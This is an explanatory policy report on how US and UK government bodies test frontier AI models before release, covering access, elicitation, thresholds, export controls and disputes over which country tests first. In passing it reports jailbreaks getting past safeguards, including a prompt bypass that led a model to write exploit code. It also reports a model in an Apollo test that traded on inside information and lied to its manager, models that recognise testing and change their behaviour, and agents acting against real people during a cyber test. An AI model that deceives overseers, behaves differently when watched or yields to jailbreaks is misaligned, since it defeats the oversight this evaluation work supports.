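# Government testing of frontier AI models before release: access, computing power, held-out tests, thresholds and auditors

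## What pre-release testing is and who does it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It can write software, answer biology questions and operate other programs, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Pre-release testing is the attempt to find out what such a model can do, and how it behaves, before the public or selected customers can use it.

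Developers test their own models, and in recent years some have also let outsiders test them, chiefly two government bodies. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), founded as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both work by agreement with developers, and most government access to unreleased models has been voluntary.

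### What the tests measure

Testers call their tests evaluations. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper for UK AISI, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defines them as assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties". This definition is broad enough to cover what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and what it does without being instructed to. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

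A capability test measures what the model can do. The simplest kind is a set of questions with known answers. Agent tasks, in which the model has to get something done inside a sealed virtual computer, come closer to real use. *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), the US and UK AI Safety Institutes' technical report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes the procedure step by step. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed command. The software runs the command, adds the output to the record and repeats the process until the model finishes or runs out of steps.

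Scores on such tasks depend a good deal on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Where a user could easily check whether an attempt had worked, the institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in N attempts. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the same model would score about 10% with one try per task and about 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Tools also affect scores. Without them, Claude scored well below human experts on most of the biology questions, but with bioinformatics software it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. When the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 a few weeks later, the version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their prompts and added ways for it to recover from errors. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation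 of OpenAI's o1 Model* acknowledges that a better-tuned version might score higher. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, while a high score is fairly good evidence that the model has it, provided it did not see the answers in training.

Testers can also measure a model's capability with a human uplift study, which compares volunteers who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

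Safeguards are the refusals and filters that a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers attack them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer that the model should refuse. In the Claude test, CAISI used publicly available jailbreaks, and UK AISI added some of its own. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the safeguards were bypassed in most cases in the American tests and "routinely" in the British ones. How much this matters depends on the model's capability, since a jailbroken model without useful knowledge of attacks is not much help to an attacker. Safeguards can also hide what a model is capable of, because a refusal can look like an inability on a score sheet. Developers therefore often give government testers a reduced-safeguards model, a version with the refusals and filters weakened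 or removed.

Tests of a model's own conduct examine what it does when nobody has asked it to do harm. In an early example, Apollo Research, a partner of UK AISI, had a language model act as a stock trader for a fictional company. The model knew that insider trading was illegal. One "colleague" told it that the firm was close to bankruptcy, and another gave it a tip about a coming merger. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that the model bought the stock 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked about inside information. UK AISI called this a demonstration of a single case, with no bearing on how often such things happen in real use.

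Tests of conduct work only if the model behaves under test as it would elsewhere, a weakness that question sets share to a lesser degree. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour in response.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff know the model best and can test it throughout training, but their employer also wants to sell it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* of November 2023, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework." Most evaluations of the most advanced models then took place inside the leading companies, and the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology complained that outsiders could not verify the results.

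A contractor brings outside skill. Where the developer pays, though, the developer can usually also choose the questions and decide whether to hire the same firm again. (Governments use outside firms too. UK AISI's early work on hacking drew on the security company Trail of Bits.)

A government body does not need the developer's money, and it can draw on knowledge that private testers cannot get. For the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped CAISSI with the cyber tasks, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. But such a body may have no say over what happens after the tests. In *Our First Year*, UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety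 of a model.

An accredited auditor is a private body that a higher authority has formally recognised as competent and impartial, much as regulators license the accountants who audit companies. The developer may still pay the auditor, but a lenient auditor risks losing its accreditation. Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and in February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute wrote that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice".

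Several of these testers may work on the same release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that both government institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents, assessed it independently.

### The roles behind a test

Besides running the test, somebody has to give the testers access, pay for the computing power, write the questions and keep them secret, decide what score is too high, vouch for the testers, and act on the result. One body can hold all six of these roles, or each can go to a different body. The last column below applies the list to the Claude test of autumn 2024, as described by NIST and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.

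| Role | What the holder controls | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who sees the model, which version, for how long | Anthropic gave both institutes a limited period before release |
| Computing power | How many tasks, attempts and steps the testers can afford | "Finite resources"; NIST's summary names no payer |
| Tests | What the model faces, and whether the developer could have trained on it | CAISSI used public tests; UK AISI mixed public and private ones |
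| Threshold | Which result changes how the model is treated | Neither institute published one |
| Accreditation | Who counts as a competent and impartial tester | No outside accreditor |
| Power to act | Whether the release goes ahead, late, restricted or not at all | Anthropic |

The institutes said explicitly that nobody should read their results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. But they gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model, so the company could have acted on them.

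The choice of tests alone can change how a model ranks, even when everyone acts in good faith. The upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of CAISI's 40 public hacking challenges, slightly behind the 35% solved by the best of the older models tested for comparison. On UK AISI's 47 challenges, 32 of them private, it led on the "apprentice" level tasks by 36% to 29%. The order was reversed for o1, which led by 45% to 35% on the American set and trailed by 36% to 46% on the British apprentice tasks.

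These results support only limited conclusions because the British figures cover only one level of difficulty, the two teams built their agents differently, and the samples are small. The institutes estimated the uncertainty of a score by dividing the spread of results across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. For a score of 32.5% (13 of 40 tasks solved), the uncertainty is between seven and eight percentage points, about three times the gap between Claude and its rival. Still, a government that saw only one of the two sets of results would have ranked the models differently depending on which set it saw.

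Suppose a model solves 38 of 100 hacking tasks. If its developer wrote the tasks, ran them on its own machines and decided beforehand that only a score of 50 would call for extra precautions, the model passes and goes on sale. If instead a government body wrote the tasks and kept them secret, and a regulator with the power to hold back a release had set the threshold at 30, the same score stops the launch. Without that power, the regulator could only report the score in a letter, which the developer would be free to ignore. If the regulator can block the release but the developer supplies the computers, and only enough of them for one attempt at each task, 38 is closer to a minimum. An attacker with more patience and a bigger budget would probably solve more tasks, and the regulator does not know how many more.

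### How the arrangements began

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that their systems would undergo internal and external security testing before release, according to the standards organisation ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies had joined by September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

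Sunak announced the British institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) by his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. The United States announced its own on 1 November, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The same day, a two-day AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. In the summit's closing statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries (not including China), the European Union and ten companies backed tests before and after release. The governments also accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders carry out the tests.

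UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, and in April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to build compatible testing capacity. The two published the first results of their joint pre-release tests in November 2024, for Claude, and in December, for o1.

The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and that June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared, the American centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred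 term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The list of tasks on the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the same as Lutnick's 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

One of those tasks is still to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers. CAISSI's predecessor signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Executive Order 14409 has since singled out models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The British government was planning by late 2024 to give UK AISI a statutory basis. The European Union has gone further and given itself legal powers to test models.

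## Which models the US government sees before release, and for how long

Pre-release testing needs rules for which models the testers see and how long they have to test them. The United States set out these rules first in agreements with individual developers and then in Executive Order 14409. In June 2026 officials also restricted two companies' models by other means, and those cases are the best evidence of how voluntary the system is.

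### The agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, reached its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That phrase doesn't specify which models count as major or how many days the access lasts. The agreements did not cover frontier developers that had not signed one, and made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

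On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, the agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment after release and other research, and allow testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

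CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many took place before release, so the total is poor evidence of how often the government saw a model first, though it is good evidence that the programme was operating. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, although a review could still affect how and when a model came out.

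### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers.

A developer can first ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model, meaning its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which the order leaves to the framework.

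The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The order does not list any, but its stated aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under an earlier section, agencies should help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On the day of signing, the White House wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under the order to get its model back.

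The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, which can be before public release. If a developer plans to give its partners the model on 10 November and put it on sale on 1 December, the 30 days end on 10 November. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) instead described the period as one before public release.

| Date | What happens under the order |
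|---|---|
| September | The developer asks whether its model is covered, and the NSA director decides. The order sets no deadline for the answer. |
| 11 October | Earliest day on which the 30-day period can begin |
| 10 November | Trusted partners get the model |
| 1 December | The public gets the model |

In this example, the government sees the model up to 51 days before the public does, and partners also have it for the last 21. If the developer gave partners only three days, the total would fall to 33. The 30 days before partners get access are a maximum, so a one-week review would also comply with the order. A developer that skips the partner stage has no date from which to count back the 30 days, because the order sets no separate period before public release.

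It is also unclear when the period begins. The NSA can hardly benchmark a model without using it, so some testing probably has to come before the decision on whether the model is covered. The order does not settle whether the time spent on that testing counts towards the 30 days.

An earlier draft asked for access at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 20 May. In the example, that would mean access by 2 September. Trump was due to sign the draft in front of technology executives on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony when some of them were already flying in. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly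 told him of a worry in the industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but conceded that the 90-day period is a real drawback for developers that take part, since they release their models later than those that do not. They also doubted that CAISI had the staff and resources to do the testing, noting that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, testers would be reviewing about six models at a time with a 90-day period and about two with a 30-day period.

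The case for more time is that thorough tests are slow. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier reviews and that the government now felt ready to test a model alone. The Congressional Research Service lists possible gaps in the signed order, including a review too short to find the risks, developers who decline to take part, and criteria that are too narrow.

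Some critics thought the scheme was less voluntary than its wording suggested. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." His point is strongest for models already on the market, because the NSA can test those without permission. Before release, the agency would normally need the developer's help. The law firm Ropes & Gray expected pressure to build more slowly, with companies that stay out risking their reputations once competitors have joined.

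### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market without using the order. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic disabled both late on Friday 12 June (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

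Lutnick had sent Anthropic a letter that required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked all users from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. It did raise the general concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story.

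A report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. The researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards with prompts, and Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

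Anthropic says US officials had already tried to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, as had UK AISI and private firms. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. CAISI later tested both the old safeguards and the improved ones, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the developer's summary of a government finding, and Anthropic had good reason to publish it. But if it is roughly right, a good result in government tests did not protect the company three days after launch.

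The decision seems to have been made largely outside the testing system. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place or was required (S&P Global, 2026).

Section 3(c) did not block the directive, because it only limits what officials can read into section 3, and Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. It is unclear whether those authorize the directive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented. Lutnick's letter treated remote use of a model as an export, but the department had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada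 was suing to have the directive struck down.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations on a list attached to his letter, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, but the department kept the option of requiring a licence again if circumstances changed "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the letter as quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane.

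Anthropic has published commitments that add another trigger for pre-release testing. It promised the government expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Those areas extend beyond cyber capabilities, and the company did not say who would judge whether a model qualifies. Anthropic describes this as collaboration, and it had worked with the government on such tests for nearly two years. But the commitments are not voluntary in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic has just had its best products taken away and may lose them again if it breaks its word. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process.

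### The limits on GPT-5.6

In the same month, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

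OpenAI opened the preview to around 20 companies on 26 June. It released the model to the public on 9 July, after the White House had reportedly cleared it (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month before the companies got it, so the government first saw it about six weeks before the public. This sequence is close to the one in the order, although the framework did not exist yet. It is unclear how much of that first month was hands-on testing, because the previews included meetings between Altman and the White House.

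Accounts differ on who picked the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called the step voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

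The White House denied that it approves releases. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story from July, quotes an official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But two anonymous sources told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. One said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future partner programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

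The denial describes the order correctly, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's use of a legal directive to keep Anthropic's models from foreign users. The OpenAI case is less clear. No law obliged the company to agree, and Axios' source said that it had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so the request was probably more than a veiled threat. But OpenAI answered it less than two weeks after Lutnick had shown that he could restrict a company's models with a letter. The claim about future partner programmes has the weakest support, since it rests on one unnamed person. Google said that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, and Forlini mentions no dispute over that release.

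### The unpublished framework

The agencies completed the order's voluntary framework in early August. On 4 August the White House briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to show the document to anyone outside the process, and CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders learned what they know of its contents from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

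According to these accounts, the framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. The order's category, by contrast, depends only on cyber capabilities, whether or not a model is open. The framework now excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

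Excluding open models fits the administration's wish to see American open-source AI adopted around the world, which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross set out in August, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). A voluntary scheme would not have brought in the strong Chinese open models anyway. It works only on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that", a source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the framework also leaves out American open models, which cannot be withdrawn if a problem is found after release. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

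According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the government also wants models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers then see roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards. But they learn of problems when the developer has the least time to fix them, and they learn nothing about earlier versions that the developer's staff may have used for months.

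During the review, the models are to be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs, and "employees" will have limited access. Nolan reads this as a restriction on the developer's staff, which would limit a company's internal use of an unreleased model. But the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government holds a model, so "employees" could equally mean government officials.

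"We want access to all the models", the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference later in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. If he meant access for review, this would go far beyond covered frontier models. But the NSA is also a customer for AI, and he may have been speaking about that role. "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government system or getting a model for security tests. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model, or whether the voluntary programme was running yet.

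### Smaller developers and the case for secrecy

Companies that were not at the briefing may not volunteer for a review whose terms they have not seen, industry sources told Semafor (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Developers of open-weight models do not know whether they could submit one. Some of them told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others see an advantage in being excluded, because a company trying to catch up with the leaders has fewer obstacles if nobody reviews its models.

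The choice of partners raises a similar problem for companies that use AI. A bank or security firm with early access can find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers get a comparable tool, while firms without access have to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the scheme, warned that choosing partners gives officials "a lever to pick winners and losers".

People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation have objected to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the regulated companies can read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any outcome. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent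 advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a left-right coalition was calling for the framework to be published.

The White House did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons for secrecy, so the reasons given here are inferred. The order classifies the cyber benchmark, with good reason, because a developer could train a model on published tasks and an attacker could learn from them what the government tests for. Details of where the models are kept and how access is logged would help a thief. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target. Developers also want to keep unreleased products confidential. The order does not require publication of the framework.

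These reasons apply to test tasks, security arrangements and trade secrets. They are much weaker for the definition of a "state-of-the-art" model, how to apply for review, or the criteria for choosing partners. The government could publish those parts and keep the rest in a classified annex, so a small developer would at least know whether to apply.

The secrecy may also extend to test results. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

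## Which government tests first: the United Kingdom and the United States

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. For years before that, the question of which government tested first had caused little trouble. American and British testers both had the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and according to Anthropic both tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026.

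### How the British institute gets its models

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and only new legislation could give it one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It relies on goodwill and on agreements with developers, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that it lists among its featured work. Such a memorandum records what both sides intend, and courts normally cannot enforce it.

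Developers also benefit from the testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, and a company would rather learn of these from a government laboratory than from an attacker. The institute also chooses models on broader grounds than the American Executive Order 14409, under which they are chosen only for their cyber capabilities. In its first year, the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general-purpose ability.

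UK AISI has not asked for powers to compel developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it states that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to help industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was due to warn in a speech the same day that developers cannot be left to regulate themselves. The two positions are compatible, since a technical body can leave compulsion to ministers. But the legal changes Butcher describes concern how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, not access to models.

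The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

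A statute would help less than it might seem. As the committee observes, firms in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could probably make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the American government then forbade the developer to share the model with foreigners, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the developer would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. The statute would therefore work best when only the company was reluctant to give access, and would work rather badly if the American government objected.

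### The request of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, with relaxed safeguards (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). UK AISI did not get access. According to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said in its announcement that only "a set of US organisations" had the model, and that it was working with the US government to add more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. In response to press reports, the Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not address its lack of access to the model.

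In the week of that launch, UK AISI tested Astra, a new OpenAI model whose cyber capability OpenAI classes as "critical". British testers could therefore still get access to a comparable model from another American company at that point, whatever the reason they lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reporting. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason that "they’re American companies" and called the practice "our policy with every new frontier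 model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

Neither official's name is public. According to Stan, Anthropic would not discuss the request with Politico, OpenAI would not discuss it with Bloomberg, and the White House did not answer either outlet. The facts about Mythos 5.1 are firmer because they come from Anthropic's announcement and from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Anthropic probably held the model back because of the request, but that is an inference. Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed so far.

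It is less clear whether the request affected three other models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted them as a second blow to the institute within a month, but it relied on Politico's sources, and neither company had confirmed the claim by the time of publication. The models were already out by the day of Politico's report, so UK AISI could have tested the public versions like any other customer. It stood to lose the time before release and access to any version with reduced safeguards.

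The date of the request is also uncertain. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would put the order no later than 1 September. If it already covered both companies then, the British test of Astra needs explaining. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra but not with Mythos. That would also fit the official's claim that the policy was old, since the United States may usually have tested first and finished early enough for the British to test before launch. Alternatively, the request may have reached OpenAI later, or the official may have been describing a new policy as an old one.

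### How access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. In a summary of the Telegraph's report, Butcher credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan for the reversal and says the institute regained access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, which Politico had not named when it reported the request.

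These reports give no terms, so it is unclear whether American agencies keep a head start, whether they can ask for a longer one when a model worries them, and whether the British receive the same version of a model as the Americans. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. This understates the gap, because American organisations had by then had access to Mythos 5.1 for 40 days.

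The practical loss was probably smaller than 40 days suggests. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in August and could resume most testing only in the week of 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic designed Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but the institute could not have run its highest-risk cyber tests on it for most of September anyway.

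UK AISI still has no legal right to access these models, so the White House could make the same request again and developers would be free to comply. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should stop relying on privileged access.

### The case for going first and the case for testing together

The American argument about security has some merit. The first users of a model that is good at finding software flaws can use it to repair their own systems, and each additional holder is another place from which the model, or details of what it found, could leak. In August, UK AISI's AI agents acted against real people during a cyber test. This gave Washington a better reason for caution than the nationality of the companies, although the institute describes the incident as one of several such incidents across the sector.

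How much a few weeks of British testing adds to the risk of theft depends on how secure the model already was. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. If Irving is right, a thief would probably do better to attack the developer than the British government.

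The argument for letting a developer's home government test first is that it has the power to act on a bad result. The US government, for example, can stop an American company from releasing a model. A developer also avoids conflicting demands from several governments if one of them leads. But where a company is registered has little to do with where its model will do damage. The first Claude Mythos set off crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, Jones writes, and Canada's finance minister called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". Banks in Toronto and London use much of the same software as banks in New York. When American testers find a flaw in a common product and the maker repairs it, all its users benefit, but this doesn't help systems that are used only in Britain.

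Parallel testing also lets each country check the other's results. The joint tests of 2024 ranked models differently depending on which country had chosen the tasks. The two countries' testers also draw on different state expertise, with the NSA working on the American side and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helping UK AISI to secure its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that UK AISI could be an "honest broker", since it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. This is more convincing for research on shared problems than for testing before release, which UK AISI can't start without permission from one of those superpowers.

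Much of the disagreement is about how many days of early access testers get. In the earlier example, a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before trusted partners get it, and releases it publicly 21 days after that. The table shows how long British testers would have before public release, and how this changes if the partner stage lasts only three days.

| Order of testing | Days for UK AISI, 21-day partner stage | Days for UK AISI, 3-day partner stage |
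|---|---|---|
| Both governments start together | 51 | 33 |
| The US starts a week earlier | 44 | 26 |
| The US takes its full 30 days first | 21 | 3 |

A week's head start for American agencies would do the British little harm. The agencies could run a first round of tests and raise an alarm if they found something serious, but hospitals and utilities would not have time to repair their systems. A government that wants its own networks secure before any ally sees the model will therefore ask for the whole 30 days, or for more. If the partner stage is short, the developer then has to delay its launch or leave British testers three days, enough for little more than a quick check. An agreement that fixes the order of testing but not the length of the wait does not protect the second government from this.

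### Joint work, and what other countries can learn

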